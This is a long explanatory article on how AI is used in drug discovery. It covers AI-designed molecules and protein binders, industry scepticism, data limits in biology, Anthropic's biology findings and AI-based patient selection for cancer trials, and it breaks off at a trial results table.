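Fiona Marshall, who heads biomedical research at Novartis, gives an example of the whole cycle in *Here’s how AI is reshaping drug discovery* (Marshall, 2026). She explains that for Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that destroys nerve cells in the brain, the company wanted to remove a protein from patients' cells altogether. It planned to do this with a molecular glue degrader, a type of drug that sticks the unwanted protein to the cell's own waste system, which then breaks it down. The molecule therefore has to fit two proteins at once. Novartis also wanted one that patients could swallow and that would pass from the blood into the brain, which keeps most compounds out. Chemists had found it hard to combine these properties.

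The Novartis team used generative AI to design 15 million compounds and built models to predict their important properties, including whether they would reach the brain. It then worked with around 60 of them in the laboratory. Marshall writes that the alternative was to make thousands. A new compound can take a chemist weeks to make, so this saves a lot of time. The Next Web's article is titled *AI can screen 15 million molecules in a day* (2026), but Marshall doesn't say how long the computing took.

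The project produced what Marshall calls a "potent, brain-penetrant molecular scaffold", a core structure that chemists will keep modifying. In the kidney example, this would come after the first compounds that dimmed the glow and before compound 212, the finished candidate.

The ratio of 15 million to 60 shows only how far the team narrowed the list, and picking 60 designs at random would have given the same ratio. Judging the models requires knowing how many of the 60 worked and how many would have worked if experienced chemists had chosen them, and Marshall reports neither. The scaffold is better evidence, because if potent compounds that reach the brain are as rare as chemists' past difficulties suggest, 60 random picks would probably not have included one.

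### Designed proteins and how often they bind

Many drugs, including antibodies, are proteins, and AI companies have published hit rates for the proteins they design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, posted on 24 November 2026, reports laboratory evidence of binding for five targets. OpenAI gave its general-purpose model GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structure of each target, and the model designed small proteins to bind to it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that, for an immune-cell receptor called IL-7Rα, the model proposed two ways for the proteins to fit together, then wrote and ran code to search for shapes and amino acids that would support them. Onava, a protein company, made and tested 322 designs, of which 35 (10.9 percent) bound.

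The hits were spread unevenly across the targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 for IL-17A, a signal involved in inflammation, and only one for TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells. But a project needs only one good starting point, and an average of 64 designs per target is few enough for a laboratory to test them all.

らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models design proteins "without calling specialized biology models to generate those designs". In the binding experiment, this was true only of the three-dimensional designs. 凤凰网 points out that specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. In a second experiment, the GPT-6 models also wrote sequences, but for proteins that already bound their targets. Of 182 new versions of the binding loops of nanobodies,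 a small type of antibody, 70 percent bound, as did 66 percent of 272 rewritten pieces of antibody drugs. Altering a working binder is easier than inventing one, so these rates are weak evidence of how GPT-6 would do with a new target.

Other groups have reported higher rates for new binders. The specialised model RFdiffusion reached 19 percent in its original 2023 paper, also on five targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* gives 22 to 35 percent for Anthropic's Claude, depending on the set-up. The American research institute Biohub reports 36 to 88 percent for small proteins designed with its model ESMFold2. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the groups mostly chose different targets. OpenAI also notes that the rate depends on what counts as binding and on how strictly a team filters its designs before testing. If a filter removes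 half the designs but none of the binders, the hit rate doubles even though the model designed no more binders.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, published in August 2026, reports that Claude designed binders for 14 of 15 targets. Two outside laboratories made and tested them. Claude did this with little expert help, though designing binders normally takes specialists days of work with several programs. Anthropic put the necessary know-how into a single prompt, which did not tell Claude where on the target to bind or what the new protein should look like (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*).

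However, other people had already designed binders for these targets. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories, says Anthropic chose them from Adaptyv's earlier competitions and benchmarks. According to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, Claude had access to the entries in four of six contests but was told not to start from existing binders. For most targets, Claude had a higher hit rate than the contestants, and its best design was stronger than the winner's. A company working on a new target would have no such entries to consult.

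### What binding leaves unsettled

A molecule that binds in a dish still has to reach the right part of the body, last long enough to work, and do little harm. Marshall writes that chemists juggle 20 or 30 properties at once. Software can now predict many of these properties, but small errors add up. Suppose that a drug must meet 20 requirements, and that when the software predicts a molecule will meet one of them, it is right 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that a molecule with 20 good predictions really meets all 20 requirements is

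0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

Of 60 such molecules, about 7 would meet every requirement. If each prediction were right 80 percent of the time, the expected number would be less than one. Real errors are often related, which improves these odds somewhat, but the calculation shows why chemists still expect surprises from molecules that are predicted to meet every requirement.

A drug that binds its target more tightly can easily lose that advantage if the body absorbs less of it or breaks it down faster. In a hypothetical case, software designs a rival to compound 212 that binds K1 ten times as tightly. Half of a 100-milligram tablet of the rival crosses the gut wall, and the liver destroys 60 percent of that before it reaches the rest of the body, which leaves 20 milligrams. The body then removes half of what remains every 4 hours, so about 0.3 milligrams are left after a day. If 80 milligrams of compound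 212 reach the rest of the body and the body takes a full day to remove half, 40 milligrams are left. The rival's tighter binding would not make up for having less than a hundredth as much drug in the body.

Doctors could give the rival in larger or more frequent doses, but this is safe only if the dose that harms is far enough above the dose that helps. The gap between the two depends partly on what else the molecule binds. AI can help predict toxicity. Novartis has collected more than 30 years of its own animal and human studies in one database, and used it to build a model that predicts harm to the heart. Marshall reports that the model flagged some otherwise promising molecules and that laboratory tests confirmed the risk. Such models should work best for kinds of harm that earlier drugs have caused. There is little data to train them on when a drug acts on the body in a new way.

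Small designed proteins would probably have to be injected, because the gut digests most proteins. The immune system may also attack them as foreign. Anthropic itself cautions, in a passage pharmaphorum quotes, that these small binders "are not a standard therapeutic modality for drugs". A protein may also bind to its target without blocking it. If it sticks to a part of K1 with no role in scarring, it would count as a hit in the laboratory but do nothing for the kidney. As oaoage notes, the OpenAI designs have yet to be tested for specificity, stability, biological activity and safety.

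A company must also be able to manufacture the drug. A laboratory needs a few milligrams of a compound for its first tests, while a company selling a daily tablet may need tonnes of it at consistent purity. A compound that takes 20 chemical steps to make may be fine for laboratory tests but far too expensive to mass-produce. Designers can set the model to favour compounds that are easier to make, which helps to rule out the worst designs, but engineers still have to develop the manufacturing process.

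Even a molecule that passes all these tests will fail if its target does not matter to the disease. Researchers have known since 1993 which gene causes Huntington's disease, and the Swiss drugmaker Roche developed a drug, tominersen, that lowers the amount of the protein the gene encodes. In 2021 Roche stopped giving it to patients in a phase 3 trial because an independent committee judged that the likely benefits did not outweigh the risks. The dose, the timing or the drug itself may have been the problem, so the result does not rule out the target. Marshall does not name the protein that Novartis wants its glue to remove, but removing it will also have to help patients.

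### Vertex's test of 50 AI companies

According to 金融界, Vertex had about 50 AI companies work through its data on 10,000 drug compounds, and none developed an effective drug. Jeff Leiden of Vertex concluded that AI does not work on its own. He added that Vertex had looked at most of the companies that claim otherwise and that, in its experience, their claims were untrue. 东方财富网 gives the same numbers in its summary of the *Wall Street Journal* report, but says the companies did not produce a "usable" drug.

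The result counts against the sales pitch that a company can supply its data and get a drug back from the software. If each of the 50 companies had an independent 10 percent chance of success, all of them would fail only about once in 200 times, since 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. With a 2 percent chance each, they would all fail more than a third of the time. So the test suggests that any one company was unlikely to succeed, at least with the methods of the time. This assumes that the attempts were independent, but all 50 companies had the same data. If those data were not enough to find a drug, all 50 would have failed however good their models were.

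Beyond that, the test is hard to interpret, because Vertex has not published the dates, the models, the task or the measure of success. The measure matters most. If an effective drug means one that has been shown to work in patients, hardly any company could have passed within a few years, with or without AI. If it means a candidate fit for human trials, 50 failures are much more damaging. The dates matter because an attempt made in 2019 would predate AlphaFold 2 and nearly every other model described here. It would also help to know whether Vertex's own chemists had already searched the same 10,000 compounds without success, because in that case the AI companies did no worse than the chemists.

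Pfizer's tests of FLOWR.ROOT suggest one way good models could fail on a company's private data. Cremer and colleagues tried the model on four of Pfizer's own projects, which covered inflammation, neurodegenerative disease and cancer. They held back 80 to 100 measured compounds in each project and had the model predict each compound's strength. The table gives the results as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average every time, and negative for predictions worse than that.

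| Pfizer project | Measured compounds | R² before tuning | R² after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,073 | −1.58 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 730 | −0.67 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 229 | −0.10 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 618 | −0.13 | 0.45 |

Before tuning, FLOWR.ROOT was worse than useless on all four projects, although it had done very well on public benchmarks. Boltz-2, a leading model from outside Pfizer, also failed on all four. The team then trained FLOWR.ROOT further on the remaining compounds from each project, and its predictions became useful, though still far from perfect. These results may overstate how well the model would do in practice, because the team chose the test compounds at random, so many probably had close relatives in the training data. In a real project, the model must make predictions about compounds that nobody has made yet. Cremer and colleagues also tested something closer to this by tuning the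 model on older compounds from a former Roche project and predicting newer ones, and it did very well. But that project's target is well studied, and the original training data may have included some of the same compounds.

If Vertex's 50 companies applied ready-made models to unfamiliar compounds, their failure was to be expected from Pfizer's results. If they tuned their models on data for 10,000 compounds, about ten times as many as in Pfizer's largest project, their failure is more surprising. Either way, Leiden's conclusion that AI does not work on its own is close to the view of Pfizer's researchers, who describe models like their own as "adaptive companions rather than standalone tools".

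### Ricks's objection, and a more favourable view from Pfizer

David Ricks of Eli Lilly made a broader criticism of general language models on the podcast *Plain English* in March 2026. If you simply ask AI models to solve biology or chemistry questions, he said, "they're not particularly good at it." According to Fortune, he said this was because the models learn from human language and not from "the language of chemistry, physics, and biology". Ricks thought that machines could predict some things well, such as the structure of a protein, and wanted more models built for narrow problems of that kind. Lilly uses AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

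Later results have made part of this criticism out of date, and it is no longer fair to say that general models are poor at biology and chemistry problems across the board. Five months after the interview, Anthropic published Claude's protein binders. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 correctly predicted how a small molecule sits in a protein's pocket 93 percent of the time, against 50 percent for the specialised program DiffDock-L, according to oaoage. OpenAI acknowledges that the models may have memorised some of the answers to its benchmarks, but memorisation cannot explain new proteins that bind in a laboratory.

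Ricks's preference for specialised models has held up better. Claude designed its binders using existing protein-design tools, and OpenAI needed specialised models to complete and select its designs. OpenAI also offers a separate life sciences model, which its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes as having a deeper understanding of chemistry, protein engineering and genomics. General models may turn out to be most useful for running specialised ones, a possibility Ricks left out when he contrasted the two.

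Ricks also said that predicting a protein's structure was "one maybe 1,000th" of the problems in drug discovery. Designing a binder solves a few more, but most of the properties on Marshall's list remain to be worked out. No AI-discovered drug had won FDA approval by the end of 2025.

Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, takes a more favourable view of AI-designed molecules. His company's research gives that view some support, since tuning improved FLOWR.ROOT's predictions on all four projects, even the one with only about 100 compounds to learn from. But chemists had to make and measure those compounds first. For a target that nobody has worked on, Pfizer would have no such data, and its model would at first be about as unreliable as it was before tuning.

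## Why the executives say biology is the main obstacle

The shortage of data that limits Pfizer's design model is, in the executives' view, a problem for human biology as a whole. When Pascal Soriot of AstraZeneca says that biology is complicated, it can sound like a general plea for patience, but the argument behind it has definite steps:

1. AI models learn from data, and their predictions are reliable only for things similar to what the data describe.
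2. The existing data describe a small part of human biology.
3. Nobody can work out the missing facts by reasoning alone. Researchers have to get them by experiment, and experiments on living things are slow.
4. So better AI will not cure most diseases within ten years.

AlphaFold's success supports the claim about data. Google DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures, which laboratories had spent half a century working out and sharing. Nobody has a comparable collection showing how a human brain ages cell by cell.

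But the conclusion also assumes that cures depend on the missing facts, and that AI can't make the experiments much faster or greatly reduce how many are needed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic rejects the second assumption.

### Five percent of what?

In a November interview with the *Financial Times*, Novartis chief Vas Narasimhan said that AI will probably not cure cancer within five to ten years, because scientists understand only about 5 percent of what happens in the human body (Stenlund, 2026, *Novartis vd*). He said people understand a much larger share of language and computer code, so AI models can learn and predict those far better. According to קאהאן, he also thinks the technology industry looks at medicine with an engineer's mindset.

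The rest of the interview was more hopeful. Narasimhan said that AI can already cut up to two years from the roughly four years of research before human trials. He hopes the share of drugs entering trials that win approval will rise from 8 percent to 12 percent, though he has also mentioned 16 percent. In 赵 (2026), *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观*, he says he disagrees with the AI companies about how long it will take to fill the gaps in knowledge, but he does not deny that AI can help fill them.

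The 5 percent is an estimate that nobody could measure as it stands, because that would take a complete list of what happens in the body, including everything scientists have yet to discover. Scientists can count narrower things, but the answer depends heavily on what they choose to count. Roughly nine in ten human proteins have at least some function on record, while approved drugs act on about 3 percent of them (667 proteins, by a 2017 count). Novartis' own *The future of medicine is here* says medicine can significantly affect under 10 percent of the 7,000 to 8,000 known diseases. That figure measures treatment, though, and doctors can understand a disease without being able to treat it.

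The vault, a hollow barrel of protein, shows why counting is so difficult. A typical human cell probably holds about 10,000 vaults. Scientists first isolated them in 1986 and have since mapped their structure in detail, but *Prokaryotic homologs of the major vault protein form engineerable vault nanocapsules* explains that their function is still unknown. Mice that lack one or another of the vault's components survive. Whether vaults belong in the 5 percent depends on whether understanding something means knowing its structure or its function.

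In drug research, the most useful meaning of "understanding biology" is probably being able to predict what happens when a drug changes something in the body. Every human trial tests such a prediction, so the industry's 8 percent success rate is a measure of that ability, though a rough one, because companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons and deliberately choose difficult diseases. The rate is close to Narasimhan's figure but, unlike his, comes from counting actual outcomes.

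How close researchers are to curing a particular disease depends on which facts the cure requires and whether they have them, so the 5 percent figure would not show how far away cures are even if it were exact. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, about a century before anyone discovered viruses, and vaccination later eradicated the disease.

### What is missing for cancer and Alzheimer's disease

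Cancer is hard to cure partly because it is many diseases and because each case changes. Tumours in the same organ can have different mutations in different patients, and the cells within one tumour differ too. A British study of 100 early lung cancers, published in 2017, sampled several parts of each tumour and found that more than three quarters had cancer-driving changes in some parts but not others. A drug aimed at one of those changes would not stop the parts of the tumour that lack it from growing.

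Treatment then selects the cells that can survive it. A tumour the size of a grape contains something like a billion cells. Suppose that one cell in 10 million happens to have a mutation that protects it from a drug. The drug kills nearly everything, and the tumour seems to vanish from the scan, but about 100 resistant cells remain and start to grow back. If doctors add a second drug, and resistance to it is equally rare and independent, the expected number of cells that resist both is

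10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁷ = 0.00001,

so only one such tumour in 100,000 would contain a survivor. This is why oncologists combine drugs. The calculation fails if a single mutation protects against both drugs, and patients may not tolerate both at full dose.

AstraZeneca has seen this happen with its own medicines. Its lung cancer drug gefitinib blocks a faulty growth protein, EGFR, and shrinks many tumours that depend on it, but they usually grow back within about a year. In more than half of those cases, the cancer has acquired the same additional change in EGFR. The company developed osimertinib, which works despite this change. As a first treatment, it typically held the disease back for 19 months, compared with 10 for older drugs of the same kind. But tumours became resistant to osimertinib too, in several ways, some of which don't involve EGFR. A model could learn to predict these forms of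 resistance from samples taken before and after treatment, but few exist because doctors seldom take repeated samples from the same patient.

Cancer can be curable despite its complexity. In the 1960s about one in ten children with the most common childhood leukaemia survived, and in rich countries about nine in ten now do. Doctors achieved most of this improvement by combining drugs and adjusting doses over decades of trials, without fully understanding the disease. That counts against the idea that researchers must understand the biology first, although it also shows how long progress can take without that understanding.

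Researchers still disagree about what causes Alzheimer's disease. Clumps of a protein called amyloid start building up in patients' brains 15 to 20 years before they notice symptoms. Many researchers think amyloid sets off the damage, while others put more weight on another protein, tau, or on inflammation. A trial of the drug lecanemab tested the amyloid theory in about 1,800 people with early symptoms. The drug removed much of the amyloid, but over 18 months it slowed their decline by only 27 percent, a difference of less than half a point on an 18-point scale.

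That result fits two explanations. Amyloid may be only a small part of the disease, or it may start a process that continues without it, in which case the patients received the drug too late. More brain scans of patients will not easily show which explanation is right, because they show amyloid and damage together and cannot show what would have happened without the amyloid. People who inherit certain mutations that increase harmful amyloid develop the disease unusually early, often in their forties or fifties, which suggests that amyloid can start it. But researchers have to treat healthy people and wait to find out whether removing amyloid early prevents the disease. AI could help them choose whom to treat and what to measure, but it would not make the disease develop faster.

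### Why tests in cells and animals mislead

Researchers avoid some of this waiting by testing drugs in cells and animals, but those tests often fail to predict how a drug will work in people. Mice do not naturally get Alzheimer's disease, so scientists give them human genes that fill their brains with amyloid. A drug that removes the amyloid may restore such a mouse's memory, because amyloid is the only thing wrong with it, but an elderly patient has also lost nerve cells and often has damaged blood vessels. Cancer cells in a dish can mislead researchers too, because many have grown on plastic for decades, with no immune system or blood supply, and have adapted to those conditions.

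Animal tests can also miss dangers. In 2006, six male volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells. Monkeys had tolerated doses 500 times higher, but all six men became critically ill within hours. Scientists later found that a kind of immune cell that overreacted in the men lacks the antibody's target in the monkey species used for testing.

Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, thinks such tests explain much of the industry's trouble. In 2012 he and three colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though chemists had learned to make and test compounds far faster. To explain this, Scannell and Jim Bosley argued in the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2016 that the most important factor is a test's predictive validity,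 meaning how closely its results match what happens in patients. A small improvement in validity can be worth more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds.

A simplified version of their calculation shows why. Suppose a company tests *N* compounds and picks the one with the best score. Let *ρ* be the correlation between test scores and benefit to patients, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. If both follow a bell curve, the expected benefit of the chosen compound is

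*ρ* × *m*(*N*),

where *m*(*N*) is the expected score of the best of *N* compounds. Both benefit and scores are in standard deviations above the average. The top score rises slowly with *N*, from 3.2 for a thousand compounds to only 4.9 for a million. The table gives the expected benefit of the winner.

| Compounds tested | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.4 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
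| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 100,000 | 1.32 | 1.75 | 2.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 | 1.95 | 2.43 |

A company that tests a thousand compounds using a test with a correlation of 0.5 does better than one that tests a million using a test with a correlation of 0.3. When the test is poor, searching further mostly finds compounds that merely score well on it. This is a problem for software that designs molecules by the million, unless it also improves the test.

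Scannell also argues that the remaining diseases are so difficult because they tend to be those with poor tests, such as Alzheimer's and many advanced cancers. Good tests lead to good drugs, after which nobody needs the tests any more. For instance, bacteria in a dish are much like the bacteria in a patient, which helped researchers find many antibiotics in the 1940s and 1950s. If Scannell is right, the industry's past record is not evidence that biology as a whole is intractable, and a better test for one disease could quickly change the odds of finding a drug for it.

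### Models that predict how cells respond

AI might supply such tests. Several groups are building "virtual cells", models that predict how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change. A reliable model would let researchers try millions of changes on a computer and check only the most interesting ones in the laboratory.

In August 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders published a test of seven deep-learning models in *Nature Methods*. They used data from an experiment in which scientists had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in human leukaemia cells. They trained the models on all the single changes and half the pairs, then had them predict how the other pairs would affect the activity of thousands of genes. For comparison, the researchers added up the effects of the two single changes in each pair. If turning up gene A raises another gene's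 activity by 3 units and turning up gene B raises it by 2, this method predicts a rise of 5 for the pair.

All seven models made larger errors than adding the two genes' separate effects did. Addition cannot predict cases in which two genes reinforce or cancel each other, so the models had the most room to improve on it there. But they were no better at finding such cases than a method that predicted no change. In a separate test on single genes that the models had not seen disturbed, none consistently beat a prediction based on the average response.

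Some of the models had learned from millions of undisturbed cells, which helped little. A simple linear model did better when it learned from experiments that disturbed genes in other cells. Observing cells therefore seems to be a poor substitute for changing something in them and recording what happens, and only experiments can provide that data.

Other researchers dispute how much the comparison proves. Henry Miller and colleagues argued later in 2025 that common measures of error barely distinguish good predictions from bad ones, and that deep-learning models beat uninformative methods on better measures. That is easier than beating addition, however. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its State model on data from more than 100 million disturbed cells and reported that it outperformed simple methods. The models in the *Nature Methods* test had seen far less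 data of this kind, so their failure is weak evidence about the limits of newer ones. It is consistent with the claim that data are the bottleneck, which many more experiments of the right kind might ease. Even with a perfect model of leukaemia cells in a dish, researchers would still have to work out how the results apply to patients.

### Amodei's reply

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) accepts much of this. He lists scarce data, the complexity of living things and the slowness of experiments among the limits on what intelligence can do, and he calls his own predictions guesses, though he hopes they are educated. He disagrees about what AI would do. The executives mostly picture a model that analyses existing data, while Amodei imagines millions of copies of "powerful AI" working as biologists. They would choose the questions, design the experiments, direct people or robots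 to carry them out, and invent new ways to measure things.

Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Many are tools that make other research possible, such as cheap DNA sequencing or CRISPR. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests that talent matters. Some also came much later than they could have. For example, researchers had known of CRISPR's repeating DNA sequences since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn the system into an editing tool. He reasons that if ability and attention were lacking, a large supply of capable AI could increase the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. He bases the essay's central prediction on this estimate.

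He returned to the subject on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. 赵 reports him saying that progress against many diseases is too slow and that it can take decades to get from a good idea to a treatment. Some outside laboratories agree that part of the delay has little to do with biology. The Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, two large American research organisations, are using AI agents to speed up the analysis, labelling and coordination that can make projects take years, according to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026).

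Amodei challenges the weakest part of the executives' case. Experiments are necessary, but that does not mean researchers need to run as many as they do now, or that each must take as long. His argument is also a possible response to Scannell, because he expects AI to invent tools such as better tests for a disease. But scientists can confirm that a new test predicts what happens in patients only by comparing its results with patients' outcomes, which takes years for a slow disease. Past results can provide some of the comparison, but only where somebody has already tried similar drugs.

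The CRISPR example also relies on hindsight. Biologists have recorded many oddities in DNA, and most have led to nothing useful. The 25-year delay looks wasteful because everyone now knows which oddity mattered. For Amodei's argument to hold, AI would have to recognise the important ones in advance, or investigate so many that it finds them anyway.

### Anthropic's biology results

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic formed a biology group with its own laboratory to test whether general AI models can make such discoveries systematically. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, describes an early result that Claude reached "with only high-level direction from our scientists."

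The group asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that AI agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, with one planning and carrying out each task while another checked it. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and wrote 19 reports for people to review. The discovery came during a detour, when one agent was reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme and noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them.

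The new system, called ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 short DNA repeats. Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In CRISPR, similar RNAs guide an enzyme to the DNA it cuts. The few known systems that share ART's combination of features can all cut, copy or paste DNA. The statement Mion reported, that ART may be a new way of editing genes, is based on this similarity. The scientists have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses the RNAs, and they do not know what the system does for the virus.

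This is fairly good evidence for one part of Amodei's argument. Within a day, an AI system found an oddity in existing data that people had overlooked. But this doesn't settle the main question, because what ART does is one of the missing facts that only experiments can supply.

Anthropic's *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026), published on 4 November, presents the first three-dimensional structure of a vault particle from prokaryotes, the group of simple organisms that includes bacteria. AI sped up the experiments here too. The protein comes from a virus that infects bacteria, and the scientists produced it in the bacterium *E. coli*. Claude had searched about 15 billion proteins for relatives of the human vault protein and found them in 29 major groups of bacteria and 4 of archaea, another kind of single-celled organism. Athukoralage and colleagues confirmed that eight of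 these proteins form vaults. The one they studied most closely, L05, builds a shell from 96 copies, compared with 78 in the human vault, and encloses about 25 percent more space. The scientists could also enlarge the shell by lengthening the protein, which might make it useful as a container.

凤凰网's *Claude协助Anthropic首次解析原核Vault结构，3天纯化流程缩至90分钟* (2026) reports that Claude helped scientists speed up the purification of vaults, which normally takes about three days. Claude helped them adapt a method that separates particles by size, and suggested loading the contents of broken cells straight into the separating column. It then took about 90 minutes to go from processing the cells to preparing a sample for the microscope. Claude next ran the image analysis under human guidance, producing a first complete model in 34 hours and a final map in about a week. The whole study took less than four months.

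The time saved on purification matters more because the scientists screened 44 candidate proteins, not just one. Purifying them one after another would take 132 days at three days each, which is longer than the entire study, but only 66 hours at 90 minutes each. The real saving was probably smaller, because a laboratory could process several at once by either method. Still, a faster experiment lets researchers ask questions they would otherwise skip, as Amodei predicted.

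These conditions were favourable, however, because bacteria grow overnight and a microscope image shows directly whether a vault has formed. In *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026), Anthropic observed that most recent AI discoveries had come in fields where verification is relatively fast. The vault study also did not show what vaults do, though scientists now have a simpler version to experiment on, which may help them find out.

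CRISPR's history gives a sense of how much patients could gain from faster discovery. Japanese scientists described the repeats in 1987, researchers showed in 2012 that the system could serve as a programmable editing tool, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it, Vertex's therapy for inherited blood disorders, in late 2023. Suppose ART proves as useful as CRISPR and AI eliminates the 25 years between the first two steps. If the last step again took 11 years, the first treatment would arrive in 2037, just after Amodei's deadline. To meet that deadline, AI would also have to speed up turning a laboratory tool into a treatment, which includes testing it in people.

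## How AI helps find the right patients for a trial

Pascal Soriot of AstraZeneca accepts that AI can help companies choose patients for a trial. AI can predict who will respond to a drug, for instance from a protein in their tumour, and it can search health records for people who meet the trial's entry criteria. Better predictions can decide whether a trial succeeds, while better searches mostly speed up recruitment.

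### How patient choice changes the size of a trial

Suppose a new kidney drug raises a measure of kidney function by 10 points in people it can help and does nothing for anyone else. If only half the patients in a trial are people it can help, the average improvement is 5 points. The ordinary variation between patients stays the same, so the company needs more patients to see the smaller effect through it. The total number is roughly

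*N* = 31.4 × (*σ* / (*p* × *Δ*))²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation between patients, *Δ* is the effect in those the drug can help, and *p* is their share of the trial. The constant 31.4 gives the trial a four in five chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of evidence. The table assumes a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Share who can benefit | Average effect | Participants needed | Multiple of the ideal |
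|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | 126 | 1 |
| 80% | 8 points | 196 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 5 points | 502 | 4 |
| 20% | 2 points | 3,140 | 25 |

If a drug's average effect is halved, a trial needs four times as many patients to detect it. A test that raises the share of participants who can benefit from 50 to 80 percent cuts the number needed from 502 to 196. A test would do this if it caught 80 percent of the people the drug can help and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the rest. Half of those tested would then be positive, so the company would have to test about 392 people to enrol 196.

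The calculation assumes that the trial splits patients equally between drug and placebo, that everyone the drug can help benefits by the same amount, and that patients vary equally in every group. It also assumes that the drug has no effect on the other patients. Selection saves less if the drug helps them a little, and matters even more if it harms them.

AstraZeneca's lung cancer drug gefitinib is an example of how giving a drug to the wrong patients can harm them, and of how well selection can work without AI. In a 2009 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Tony Mok and colleagues compared gefitinib with chemotherapy. A test of one gene identified the patients whose tumours had a mutation in the growth protein EGFR. In those patients, the cancer worsened or the patient died at about half the rate seen with chemotherapy, but in patients without the mutation the rate was nearly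 three times as high as with chemotherapy.

Soriot hopes AI can make such judgments from many kinds of data at once. Potter reported that in June 2026 he said AstraZeneca had built an AI agent that combines clinical and laboratory data to predict whether a phase 3 trial will succeed. One trial costs the company $300 million to $500 million, so, he said, with better odds "the productivity improvement is enormous." At $400 million a trial, raising the chance of success from 60 to 70 percent would cut average spending per successful trial from about $667 million to $571 million.

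A prediction doesn't improve the drug, so AstraZeneca benefits only if it uses the prediction to cancel a weak trial or redesign it, for example by enrolling different patients. Soriot did not say how accurate the agent is, and AstraZeneca will find that hard to measure because it will never learn how the cancelled trials would have ended.

### Reading tumour slides for Dato-DXd

AstraZeneca has published much more about its use of AI to choose patients for datopotamab deruxtecan (Dato-DXd), a lung cancer drug it is developing with the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo. The drug is an antibody that carries a poison. The antibody attaches to TROP2, a protein on the surface of tumour cells. The cell then takes in the drug, and the poison separates from the antibody and kills the cell.

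The phase 3 trial TROPION-Lung01 compared Dato-DXd with the chemotherapy drug docetaxel in 604 previously treated patients with non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common kind. The trial did not select patients by biomarker. Dato-DXd delayed worsening of the disease by less than a month in the typical patient and did not significantly lengthen lives. It seemed to help patients with nonsquamous tumours but not those with squamous tumours, which arise from a different type of cell. AstraZeneca had no good biological explanation for this difference. Checking tumours for TROP2 could not explain it, because 82 to 91 percent of these cancers have some, according to the 2026 review *Innovative use of therapeutic antibodies in lung cancer*.

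The company suspected that the location of the protein mattered. Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca outlines AI-enabled TROP2 biomarker strategy for Daiichi ADC* describes the resulting test. A laboratory stains a slice of the tumour with a common dye method that makes TROP2 visible, then scans the slide. Software finds every tumour cell in the image and measures the stain in its outer membrane (*M*) and in its interior (*C*). It then calculates the share in the membrane, called the normalised membrane ratio:

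NMR = *M* / (*M* + *C*)

A cell with 40 units of stain in the membrane and 60 inside has a ratio of 0.40, and one with 70 and 30 has a ratio of 0.70. A tumour counts as positive if at least 75 percent of its cells have a ratio of 0.5585 or lower. So a positive tumour has relatively little of its TROP2 on the cell surface, the reverse of what doctors look for in most such tests. The reasoning is that TROP2 inside a cell suggests the cell readily takes it in, along with any poison attached to it. A pathologist can judge how dark a slide looks but could not measure thousands of cells one at a time.

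To develop this rule, AstraZeneca first used AI to search thousands of features and feature combinations in data from a phase 1 trial, without a theory of which would matter. The company picked the membrane ratio because it was the most closely related to how long patients went before their cancer worsened. It then set the exact cut-offs using patients from TROPION-Lung01 itself who had nonsquamous tumours and no mutation that an existing drug could target.

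The table shows the trial's results for all patients, and by tumour type and biomarker. Times are the median number of months until the cancer worsened or the patient died. A hazard ratio of 0.57 means that the rate of worsening or death in the other treatment group was 57 percent of the rate on docetaxel.

| Patients | Dato-DXd | Docetaxel | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.4 | 3.7 | 0.75 (0.62–0.91) |
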